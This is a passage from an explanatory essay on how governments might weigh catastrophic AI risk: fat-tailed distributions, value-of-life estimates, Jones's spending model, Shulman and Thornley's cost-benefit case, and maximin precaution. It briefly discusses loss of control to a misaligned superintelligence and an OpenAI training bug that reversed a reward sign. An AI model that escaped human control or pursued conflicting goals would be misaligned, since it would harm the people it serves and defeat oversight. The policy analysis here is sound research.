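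An analyst who allows for every possible spread gets a distribution with a fat tail, which makes extreme outcomes much more likely than under a bell curve. Phillips-Robins gives the example of how much the planet warms if carbon dioxide doubles. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the chance of more than five degrees of warming at about 5%. Under a bell curve, there is little chance of more than six degrees, but with a fat tail the chance of more than ten degrees is above 1%. Share prices have fat tails. The largest monthly rise in the American stock market between 1871 and 2021 was 50%, while under a bell curve with the same average and spread the expected maximum would be about 16%.

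The last step combines the fat tail with the welfare formula. This invented example compares two tails.

| Consumption falls to | Welfare loss | Fat-tail probability | Expected loss | Thin-tail probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 9 | 1 in 100 | 0.09 | 1 in 100 | 0.09 |
| A hundredth | 99 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.099 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0099 |
| A thousandth | 999 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0999 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 |

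With the thin tail, each row adds much less than the one above, and the total never far exceeds 0.1. With the fat tail, each row adds about 0.1 however far the table continues, so the total grows without limit. Weitzman's proof concerned a slightly different quantity, the amount people would give up today to secure a little extra consumption in the future, but that quantity becomes infinite for the same reason. Taken literally, this result implies that society should spend almost everything it has on reducing the risk.

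William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result holds only if both the tail is fat enough and the welfare loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. He argued that the second condition does not describe what people want, because it implies that society would pay almost any price to remove even the smallest chance of extinction. People have long known that an asteroid could destroy humanity, yet they have spent little on preventing it. Nordhaus also argued that governments could respond as they learned how sensitive the climate was. This argument is less reassuring about AI, because people who had lost control of an AI system might be unable to correct their mistake.

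Phillips-Robins agrees that an infinite loss is implausible, since nothing worse than extinction can happen to humanity's consumption and people accept small risks of death in exchange for other things. The analyst can therefore cap the loss, but the result then depends on the cap. Extending the fat-tail column from a thousandth of today's consumption down to a millionth raises the total expected loss from about 0.29 to about 0.59, even though the three added rows have a combined probability of only about 1 in 90,000.

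The same thing happens in dollars. If the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $60 billion at Posner's valuation of $600 trillion, but $8 trillion at $10 million for each of eight billion people. A safety rule that cost $1 trillion and removed the risk would fail a cost-benefit test under the first valuation and easily pass under the second. Livermore adds that even the second valuation leaves out the future lives that extinction would prevent.

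### When the value of a statistical life stops working

Valuing a life at $10 million is also problematic for large risks, because analysts derive that figure from the modest extra pay that workers accept for taking small ones.

Suppose everyone faces a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe. The Stanford economist Charles Jones does the sum at the start of his work on AI spending (Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*):

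1% × $10 million = $100,000 a person

The United States produces about $85,000 per person each year, so removing the risk would be worth more than the country's annual output. For a 10% risk, the same method gives $1 million per person, which most people could never pay.

The $10 million figure is a price for small risks, and it is an error to apply it to large ones. A worker who has already given up half her income for safety has less left, so she will pay less for further safety. Multiplying $10 million by a large risk therefore overstates what people would pay to avoid it, but may understate what they would demand to accept it. Many people would refuse a 1% chance of death for $100,000, and hardly anyone would accept certain death for $10 million. Because an AI developer imposes the risk on people who never agreed to it, there is a good case for using the amount they would demand.

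Jones defends the $100,000 by pointing out that it buys the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more, while $85,000 is one year's output per person. Spread over 20 years, the payment is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of income. That is a huge sum for a government to collect, but people could pay it. The calculation assumes that the money removes the whole risk.

### The case that ignores future generations

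In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports far more spending to prevent catastrophes. Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's distant future, often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because so many future people would never live. Shulman and Thornley think this argument is unsuitable for setting policy in a democracy because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for minute reductions in risk, which voters would not accept.

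They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Relying mainly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they combine a 10% risk from AI over the next century with 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. Allowing for overlap, the total risk is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

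They propose a package of measures including better vaccines and protective equipment, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. The benefit to the United States follows in four steps:

- 0.1 percentage points × 5/9 (the share of people killed) ≈ 0.055 percentage points less risk for each American;
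- 0.055% × 330 million Americans ≈ 181,500 expected lives saved;
- 181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion;
- $1.27 trillion, discounted at 7% a year for ten years ≈ $646 billion.

These inputs are deliberately cautious. The $7 million is the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, 7% is the highest of the usual discount rates, and the analysis excludes foreign lives. About $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. With inputs that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

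The argument depends most on the estimate that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is also the estimate with the least evidence. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This makes the claim easier to picture but gives no independent reason to believe it. On their cautious inputs, the package fails the cost-benefit test if it reduces the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

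AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the package. On the same inputs, that spending pays for itself if it reduces the risk by about 1 in 65,000. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 1 in 1,000 could easily accept that it does, but if the risk is 1 in 10 million, even eliminating it would not be enough. Ignoring future generations therefore removes one controversial premise from the argument but does not resolve the dispute about probability.

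Shulman and Thornley do give the distant future some weight, because agencies sometimes count what people would pay for moral reasons. The Justice Department, for example, noted that the benefits of a rule on access for disabled people would justify the costs even if people who did not use wheelchairs valued other people's access at only pennies each. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term prospects, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley expect this approach to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strict longtermist policy, because the most effective measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. That is plausible while governments spend so little, but Shulman and Thornley don't measure how quickly the returns fall as spending rises.

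### Jones's estimate for AI

Jones asks how much society should spend on AI's existential risk alone. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for a period of, say, ten years. Extinction then either happens or does not. They choose safety spending *x* to maximise:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the welfare they get from consumption now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after they have spent *x*, V is the value of the rest of their lives, and β discounts the future. The more they spend on safety, the less they consume and the likelier they are to survive. The best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies a simple equation:

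s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness means the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries low values. He assumes an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 times a year's consumption (about $10 million divided by $56,000). Multiplying the three gives 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 2% of its income on making AI safe.

His full model has a baseline in which the risk is 1% over ten years and money can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Future generations count for nothing. The best spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

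| Assumption | Best yearly spending (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| At most 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Since nobody knows the right values, Jones ran ten million simulations that drew them at random, with the risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs, but zero in 33%. One percent of GDP is more than $310 billion a year for the United States, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school.

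The cases where optimal spending is zero matter as much as the average. Jones shows that spending nothing is best when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. By his approximation, if the other baseline values stay the same, this is true when the risk is below about 1 in 300. At an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000, optimal spending in the baseline model would be zero, even though the model values each life at $10 million.

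That result depends on how much the first dollars spent reduce the risk. Under Jones's baseline, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points costs about a third of a year's GDP, or roughly $10 trillion. Shulman and Thornley expect a cut of that size for $400 billion, although their estimate covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. If they are right that cheap, effective safety measures remain unfunded, Jones's model could be wrong that the best amount to spend on small risks is zero.

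Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach an even larger sum in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even with probabilities of about 1%, which they match to the low estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. But they compare a future with risky AI to one in which the payment makes a good outcome certain. Their 10% is therefore the most the planner would pay for complete safety, which no known programme offers.

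### What the money would buy

Jones begins by comparing AI with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people stayed at home to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, so it might reasonably spend a similar amount on a larger risk from AI. He admits that the analogy is limited and that nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount.

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York speaking in a personal capacity, praises the boldness of Jones's paper but doubts its comparison of AI risk with Covid-19. He notes that Covid-19 caused identifiable deaths and that the costs of fighting it were well defined, while both the danger and the remedy are less clear with AI. He suggests climate change, on which the United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP, as another comparison.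 He also questions the surveys of AI researchers that Jones cites, since the wording of a question can change people's answers.

Lashkari's best objection may be that safety spending is hard to separate from the pace of AI development. Jones takes AI's progress as given and asks how much to pay for protection. But most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how companies develop AI. A rule that kept an AI system off the market for a year might need little public money but could cost a great deal by delaying products, and Jones's model doesn't include that cost.

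People commenting on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised other doubts. One feared that spending $100 billion a year would do more harm than good, noting that people who work on AI safety often accuse each other of making matters worse. Jones's equations exclude this possibility because they assume that more spending never raises the risk. Another commenter observed that some charities save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the $10 million per life that Jones assumes. This is a reason to give to those charities, but it doesn't refute Jones, because his figure measures what Americans would pay for their own safety, not where a donor could save the most lives.

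Another criticism, from *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), is that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence (one far more capable than people, with goals that conflict with theirs) would harm humans, without considering whether it would have incentives to help them. If it might have such incentives, the 1% risk should be lower. This affects Jones's results less than it seems to, because his risk also includes people using AI to kill, and he varies the figure widely.

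### Whether a million deaths at once count for more

All these calculations count a million deaths in one disaster the same as a million separate deaths. An analyst who wants to build in catastrophe aversion can replace the number of deaths, *n*, with *n*^*a*, where *a* is slightly above 1. A million deaths at once then count as about four million if *a* is 1.1, or 16 million if *a* is 1.2. For the earlier model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, the expected cost would rise from $1.37 billion to about $5.5 billion or $22 billion.

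One argument for the extra weight is that a catastrophe could cause further harm if hospitals or governments collapsed. But an analyst can estimate that harm separately, and also adding the weight would count it twice.

A person could also think that simultaneous deaths are worse in themselves. But with *a* at 1.2, an agency would pay up to 16 times as much to prevent an expected death from AI as to prevent one on the roads, and the same money might have saved 16 drivers. The surveys that Rheinberger and Treich collected give little support for that trade-off, although they mostly concerned much smaller accidents.

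Lashkari asks whether extinction is the same as the death of every individual, and Livermore's point about future lives is a reason to think it is worse. The extra loss comes from there being nobody left, and it would be the same if people died one by one. It therefore supports putting a higher price on extinction, but not on every large accident.

Kent calculated that a physics experiment would need a yearly risk of global catastrophe no higher than about 1 in 10^15 to be consistent with the risks that governments already accept under radiation policy. He thought one could respectably demand a limit many orders of magnitude lower after adding risk aversion and giving weight to future lives, which this figure leaves out. Physicists can sometimes support such tiny limits with evidence from billions of years of cosmic rays. AI developers have no similar evidence, so Kent's limit would in practice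 ban any model for which catastrophe was a credible possibility. His procedural advice is easier to apply to AI. He wanted society to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed a risky experiment, with experts who had no stake in it taking part in the debate.

### Several catastrophes at once

Suppose an agency applied Jones's baseline to seven separate threats of the same size. It would justify spending 15.8% of GDP on each, or about 111% in total. Each calculation might look reasonable alone, but no country could fund all seven responses.

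In 2015 the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed that averting all of several catastrophes may not be worthwhile, even if averting each one would be when considered alone. One reason is that each project makes society poorer, so paying for the next is a greater sacrifice. The American Economic Association explains another reason, background risk, in a summary of their work. Suppose society is deciding whether to build a defence against asteroids when a different project removes the threat of catastrophic climate change. People now face less danger overall and are more willing to live with the risk that remains, so the asteroid defence is worth less to them.

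With deaths, the effect can go in the opposite direction. Protecting people from AI is worth less if a pandemic is likely to kill them soon afterwards, so preventing the pandemic makes AI safety more valuable. Jones mentions such competing risks but expects small ones to change his results little.

Safety measures can also reduce one another's value. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points, but once one is in place, the other removes only 0.25. An agency that analysed them separately and added up the benefits would wrongly claim that the two measures removed the whole risk, because a quarter of it would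 remain.

AI risk is especially hard to assess separately because it overlaps with other threats. Testing an AI model for weapons knowledge reduces the risk from both AI and pandemics, so two agencies could each count the same lives saved. An official comparing whole packages of measures would avoid this double counting, but American agencies normally analyse one rule at a time.

### Phillips-Robins's amendment to Circular A-4

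These difficulties led Phillips-Robins to propose amending Circular A-4 so that agencies would still apply quantified cost-benefit analysis to catastrophic and existential risks, but would account for fat tails and uncertainty about the most important inputs. Where the result depends on a very low probability of an enormous loss, the agency would also have to make a robust qualitative case for its decision.

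For a rule requiring AI companies to test their models for weapons knowledge, such a case might explain how a model could help a novice, why a test would detect this and what the company could do about it. Someone who rejected the estimate of 1 in 10,000 could still check each step.

Phillips-Robins wants agencies to consider catastrophe before they take risky actions, such as subsidising a dangerous line of research, but doesn't want them to need more certainty than anyone can have before adopting a rule that reduces the risk. So the amendment would cover measures designed to prevent a catastrophe as well as measures with another purpose that might make one more likely.

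He distrusts the numbers partly for statistical reasons. A claim that a policy will save ten lives may well be right, while a claim that it will save billions suggests an error. When an estimate is very uncertain, an analyst should give it less weight and rely more on what similar policies have achieved. In some statistical models, a policy's expected value even falls as its advocates claim a larger benefit. Discounting large claims in this way gives some protection against fanaticism, in which a tiny probability of an enormous outcome overrides near-certain ordinary gains. It would also lead analysts to discount a correct warning about an unprecedented danger.

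The amendment would work alongside two other proposals, which matter because Circular A-4 applies only to formal rules. Non-binding principles would encourage agencies to keep a register of the catastrophic risks in their field and not to ignore a risk merely because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold. An executive order would require agencies to report each year on the relevant risks, with experts' estimates and plans for reducing them.

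Phillips-Robins does not say which should take priority when the numbers and the qualitative case conflict. He treats the numbers more as a guide to the direction of policy than as a definitive answer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced such a conflict over filtered vents and followed the numbers.

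## Precaution against the worst case

Even the adapted forms of cost-benefit analysis need a probability, or at least a range narrow enough to settle the decision. Some philosophers and lawyers think that when neither is available, policy should guard against the worst outcome. This goes further than the EU's precautionary principle, which allows regulators to act on incomplete evidence but lets them decide how much to do.

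### How maximin works

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, illustrates it with two options whose outcomes have unknown probabilities. The cautious option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, while the bold option has a best outcome of 15 and a worst of −6. Someone who follows maximin compares only −5 with −6 and picks the cautious option.

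Whether that is wise depends on what the numbers stand for. If −6 is barely worse than −5 and 15 is much better than 10, the cautious choice gives up a large possible gain to avoid a slightly worse loss. If the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, maximin is much more attractive.

The size of the gap also affects how likely the worst outcome must be before caution pays. Suppose each option ends in either its best or its worst outcome, and the worst is equally likely under both. The cautious option stays at 10 and −5, and the bold option's worst outcome varies:

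| Bold option's worst outcome | Caution has the higher expected value if the chance of the worst outcome is above |
|---|---|
| −6 | 83% |
| −60 | 8.3% |
| −600 | 0.83% |
| −6,000,000 | 1 in 1.2 million |

Maximin favours caution in every row. Caution is a poor choice in the top row unless disaster is very likely. In the bottom row, it is a good choice for someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000, but not for someone who puts it at 1 in 10 million.

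Sunstein also gives the example of a new technology that could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst. A regulator who followed maximin would ban it, because a ban rules out the $10 million loss. Sunstein thinks the regulator might reasonably do the opposite and follow maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible outcome, since society can easily bear a loss of that size.

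A regulator without probabilities might instead treat every outcome as equally likely, which philosophers call the principle of insufficient reason. In the original example, the cautious option would average 2.5 and the bold one 4.5, so she would choose the bold one. Sunstein considers this arbitrary, because having no reason to think one outcome more likely than another doesn't justify treating them as equally likely. With AI, the answer would also depend on how she listed the outcomes. Listing only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" would give catastrophe a 50% chance, but dividing "no catastrophe" into nine futures would lower that to 10%.

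### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's core principle

The philosopher John Rawls gave maximin its best-known defence in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what position they would have in it, and argued that they would protect the worst-off. But he called maximin an unusual rule and considered it plausible only under three conditions:

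- the chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them;
- the chooser cares "very little, if anything" for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the rejected options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

The case is strongest when all three conditions hold to the highest degree. The chooser then has a great deal to lose by gambling and almost nothing to gain.

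In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to defend a "core" precautionary principle, under which regulators should take precautions against the worst case whenever all three hold. He imagined a choice between two options. The first leads to either $100 or being shot, and the second to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. We might well try for the $100 if we knew the chance of being shot was one in ten million, but if we have no idea of the odds, the extra $50 doesn't seem worth the risk.

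Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic, since otherwise anyone could block any policy by inventing a terrible consequence. Writers on precaution broadly agree on this requirement, but it fits awkwardly with Rawls's first condition, because a regulator who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already judged its probability. Sunstein suggests that by unrealistic threats Gardiner must mean those we know have only a trivial chance of occurring, even if we can say nothing more exact about other threats.

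Phillips-Robins adds that the threshold should presumably differ between dangers, since a 0.01% risk of a nuclear accident might be acceptable while a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen leaking from a laboratory might not be. Regulators would need numbers to set these thresholds, and he thinks they might as well use those numbers for cost-benefit analysis. He overstates the problem a little, because judging that a risk is above some level is easier than estimating it exactly. But the problem is still serious for AI, where experts disagree about whether catastrophe is realistic at all.

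Gardiner thought his principle suited climate change and genetically modified crops. In 1983 the social theorist Jon Elster had made a similar argument about nuclear power, recommending maximin where the options have the same best outcome. Sunstein remarks that the crop and nuclear examples now look badly out of date. These cases are a reason to be less confident that maximin suits AI, although the absence of a disaster does not prove that the earlier caution was foolish.

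*There is no core to precaution* (2009) also criticizes Gardiner's principle, denying that it captures our intuitions about precaution. The paper describes several precautionary practices in navigation and argues that together they capture those intuitions better, although they can't be ranked from weak to strong. Some precautions on AI seem equally hard to rank. Requiring a company to report incidents and requiring it to guard its model against theft address different failures, and neither is a stronger version of the other.

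### When Sunstein accepts maximin

Sunstein is a critic of the precautionary principle, but he has long made an exception for catastrophe. In his book *Laws of Fear* (2005), he suggested replacing the principle with an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for cases where no one can assign probabilities to potentially catastrophic risks. His 2006 law review article "Irreversible and Catastrophic" set out two narrower principles.

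Cass Sunstein's Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle holds that when regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should be willing to accept some loss now to keep the option of preventing it later. An AI company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall the copies once it has published the weights. A regulator could therefore use the principle to justify delaying publication while researchers learn more, even if she had no objection to the company selling access to the model.

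The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst outcomes. Sunstein defends it partly on the familiar ground that the public and politicians neglect such dangers, which is a reason to do ordinary cost-benefit analysis properly and on time. He also points out that the probabilities are sometimes unknown, and only this second argument leads to maximin.

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) called the rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulation because it is likely to make people worse off. He found it attractive in four situations. In the first, the worst case is very bad and not improbable. In the second, it is highly improbable but so bad that its expected cost is still large. Conventional cost-benefit analysis may support the same measures in both of these situations. In the other two, the probability distribution has a fat tail or the regulator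 faces Knightian uncertainty. Even then, he saw a difficulty if removing the danger would be very expensive or would sacrifice very large gains.

Sunstein's 2024 article lists AI among the problems that may involve Knightian uncertainty. Under such uncertainty, a regulator cannot weigh outcomes by their probability, so Sunstein suggests that she ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much she would lose by following maximin. She can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities, as long as she can say how much worse one outcome is than another.

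He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and caution does not cause extremely large losses. He does not accept it as a general rule when removing the worst case would impose high costs or risks, create new uncertain dangers, or prevent improbable but enormous benefits, which he calls "miracles". These exceptions could cover a great deal of AI regulation.

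Sunstein finds indirect support in experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, who asked people how a society should distribute goods. Most participants wanted to maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a decent minimum, rather than simply maximise the average or make the worst-off as well off as possible. Sunstein thinks a sensible society might treat risk similarly, insisting on protection against especially bad outcomes without ignoring everything else.

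He offers no formula for the hardest cases and describes his closing paragraphs as a "mildly desperate" request for help from decision theorists. He still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable, including for AI, when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and it would be imprudent to wait and learn more. He accepts that society may end up taking too many precautions as a result.

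That last remark is hard to reconcile with his concern about lost miracles. It makes sense if the excess precautions are a few unnecessary safety tests, but less so if they stop people from developing an important medicine. Much also depends on whether waiting is imprudent. A regulator who waits a year before restricting AI is relying on researchers to learn about its dangers faster than developers add to them.

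### Maximin applied to AI

The American law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) argue less hesitantly for applying maximin to AI. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, they call AI "precisely the type of technology" for which maximin is appropriate. They point out that nobody can predict the path of AI development and that hundreds of experts have warned of a substantial risk of catastrophe. They think regulators should try to prevent plausible worst cases now instead of waiting years or decades for the uncertainty to resolve.

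Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that AI's benefits are as uncertain as its harms. This uncertainty alone doesn't favour precaution. The legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule have argued that under such uncertainty the choice between maximin and maximax is "rationally arbitrary". So Arbel and colleagues need a further reason to give the worst case priority over the best.

Arbel and colleagues give several reasons for precaution. They say that human existence is already extremely valuable and that people are likely to keep innovating without highly capable AI. They argue that there is a moral duty to err on the side of caution, because later generations can speed up AI development but nobody can reverse extinction. They also argue that many of AI's likely benefits come with harms such as unemployment, and that a government could relax the rules if it needed AI to stop an asteroid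 or a pandemic. The argument from reversibility is the best of these, although people who would have benefited from AI in the meantime would still lose out. The emergency argument is weaker, because a useful AI model might take years to develop. Arbel and colleagues anticipate this objection but don't think it justifies leaving AI unregulated.

Their proposals are strict but stop well short of a general ban:

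- A company would need a licence before developing a new AI system or using one in a new context.
- Regulators would oversee the system's design, objectives, training, testing and release.
- Companies would have to invest significant resources in alignment research, which aims to make AI pursue the goals people intend.
- Regulators could restrict or prohibit the most reckless practices, such as developing AI that repeatedly improves itself or is highly autonomous.

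An accident at OpenAI helps explain the case for oversight during training. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward that a language model was learning to maximise, so it learned to produce text that people would rate as badly as possible. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. The model was fairly harmless, but a similar mistake with a far more capable one might be harmful.

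Arbel and colleagues compared their proposals with a United States that had almost no rules for AI as a technology. A first set of rules was easier to justify then than further rules are now that California has its own law. Their suggestion about highly autonomous AI would also be more disruptive today because companies already sell AI agents.

### Is maximin trivial or too cautious?

If Rawls's conditions all hold, maximin seems too obvious to need a theory. Anyone would pay $1, for example, to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe. Regulatory disputes are rarely so easy. Sunstein notes that following maximin on climate change would mean much higher energy prices and more poverty, and that eliminating AI's worst-case risks would mean giving up extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. The rule therefore seems either to apply only to cases that are obvious without it or to require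 dropping the condition that the gains given up matter little. Some writers have dropped that condition, but Sunstein is not convinced that they should.

The triviality objection is less damaging in practice than in theory, because governments often fail to take cheap precautions against improbable disasters. A principle that required only obvious precautions would still be useful. Sunstein's two questions also make Rawls's conditions a matter of degree, which helps when the gains are neither negligible nor enormous.

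Economists have more often objected that maximin is too cautious. Suppose one option almost guarantees great wealth but has a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible outcome. The other offers a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin favours the second option, which hardly anyone would choose. Richard Musgrave and other economists concluded that the rule makes sense only for infinitely risk-averse people, who would give up any gain to avoid the slightest chance of a worse outcome.

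Sunstein answers that the example is unfair because it supplies probabilities, while maximin is a rule for people who don't have any. Someone who knows that the terrible outcome has a one-in-a-million chance should use that number. He accepts that the objection can work under bounded uncertainty. If a regulator knows that the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, strict maximin could still require her to eliminate that small risk at almost any cost.

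This reply also doesn't solve the problem that following maximin could exhaust a society's budget. Sunstein imagines a society facing perhaps 20 catastrophes of unknown probability and 20 other serious dangers with known probabilities of up to 90%. If eliminating even one catastrophe used up the whole budget, the society would have nothing left for the other dangers, even the most likely ones. A government that applied maximin to AI would have to explain why it did not also apply it to engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

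### Does Knightian uncertainty exist?

Sunstein's defence of maximin depends on people sometimes being unable to assign probabilities. Milton Friedman, following the statistician Leonard Savage, denied that such cases exist. He argued that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal how likely they think it is. Phillips-Robins gives the example of commuters who say they cannot estimate the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow. They still take the train, and would surely refuse to if they thought the chance was more than negligible.

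The Dutch book argument has a stronger conclusion, that it is irrational not to have probabilities. Suppose a woman will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if an AI company recalls a model next year, and 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if no company does. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and gets back $1, so she loses 20 cents whatever happens. To avoid a sure loss, her prices for the two tickets must add up to $1, as probabilities add up to 100%.

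But the argument assumes she must be willing to take one side of every bet. Suppose she will pay no more than 20 cents for either ticket and will not sell either for less than 80 cents. Nobody can trap her with these two tickets, and her prices describe a range from 20% to 80% instead of a single probability. Most people would refuse to bet on strange events at all, which isn't obviously irrational.

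Phillips-Robins accepts that people can refuse a bet but argues that a regulator has to decide. Even so, the regulator's decision doesn't reveal a specific probability. If she rejects a $100 million rule that would pay for itself at a risk of 1 in 137,000, she has acted as if the risk were lower than that. She may think it is 1 in 200,000 or zero, or she may not have thought about probabilities at all.

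Sunstein makes a similar point about his two Labrador Retrievers. Their reactions to cars and strange noises imply judgments about risk, but this doesn't mean the dogs never face uncertainty. He also imagines an urn with 250 balls, where drawing a blue one wins $1,000 and drawing a green one loses $1,000. Someone who has no idea how many balls are blue can still choose to play, but her choice is not evidence of how many there are. Sunstein doubts that anyone has a better basis than she has for saying whether the chance of AI causing horrific harm within 50 years is 10% or 60%.

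Whoever is right, a regulator must choose between relying on a weak estimate and concentrating on the worst case. Phillips-Robins prefers the estimate, because psychological biases affect worst-case thinking just as much as estimation and forecasters can improve their estimates as they learn. Tokson, too, has since turned to how people should estimate AI risk. But forecasters get very little feedback to learn from about loss of control.

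Sunstein thinks a stronger criticism is that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare, because regulators can usually put some bounds on the probability, such as between 1% and 5%. His only reply is that the exceptions matter and that we are living with some of them.

Precaution may not depend on Knightian uncertainty. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that it should rest on risk-avoidance rather than a dislike of unknown probabilities, and describes versions of the precautionary principle that give the worst case extra weight without ignoring other outcomes. Someone who held this view could accept a probability of 1 in 10,000 and still favour stricter rules than expected value alone would support. She would not have to refute Friedman on Knightian uncertainty, but she would have to say how much extra weight the worst case deserves.

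### When every option has the same worst case

Phillips-Robins argues that, even if Knightian uncertainty exists, maximin can fail to guide policy in practice. A policymaker facing a possible pandemic can buy vaccines, monitor waterways or restrict dangerous research, but none of these measures makes the worst outcome impossible. All her options therefore have the same worst case, and maximin cannot rank them.

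Most AI rules would leave the worst case possible. An AI model might help someone kill a million people whether the government does nothing, requires tests or requires a licence. On a strict reading, maximin therefore does not support the licensing that Arbel and colleagues propose. A perfectly enforced worldwide ban on advanced AI might do better, but a pandemic that AI could have helped to stop would remain a possible worst case.

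A defender of maximin could reply that a regulator should count only realistic outcomes, as Gardiner suggested. If licensing made a catastrophe unrealistic, the worst case under licensing would be better. But the result would then depend on an arbitrary line, such as ignoring any risk below 1 in a million. For a model that might kill a million people, a rule that cut the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 would save 90 expected lives, but it would not count as an improvement under maximin because the catastrophe would still be realistic. A rule that cut the risk from 1 in 900,000 to 1 in 1.1 million would save only 0.2 expected lives but would count as removing the worst case.

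Another possible reply is that regulators should make the worst case less likely, even if they can't rule it out. They can often tell that one measure would do this better than another without knowing either probability. For example, testing a model and blocking dangerous requests is safer than only testing it. Regulators can rank measures this way, but they can't tell from the ranking when to stop, because another precaution could nearly always reduce the danger a little more. They still need another test, such as proportionality or break-even analysis, to decide when the next precaution costs too much.

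### Does AI meet Rawls's conditions?

AI clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes if the danger is mass death. The condition about missing probabilities fits loss of control better than it fits weapons, because loss of control has no track record, while testers can measure part of the danger from weapons.

The condition that the chooser cares little for further gains is not met for AI as a whole. A person with a comfortable life might be content with the world as it is, but someone with an incurable disease would have good reason to want the medical advances AI could bring. However, a regulator rarely chooses between all of AI and none of it. A month of safety testing gives up much less than an indefinite ban, so the condition may hold for the testing but not for the ban.

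Rawls also assumed that maximin would guarantee an acceptable minimum. No single government can guarantee such a minimum with AI, because a company in another country might build the dangerous model anyway. A regulator who holds back a European model gives up its benefits for certain, while the worst case remains possible.

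## The expected-value case made by AI safety researchers

Many AI safety researchers argue from probabilities, which maximin ignores. They estimate the chance that AI wipes out humanity, multiply it by the value of everything humanity would lose, and conclude that reducing the risk should come before almost anything else.

### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013). He starts from the number of people who could still live if humanity survives. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for 100 years:

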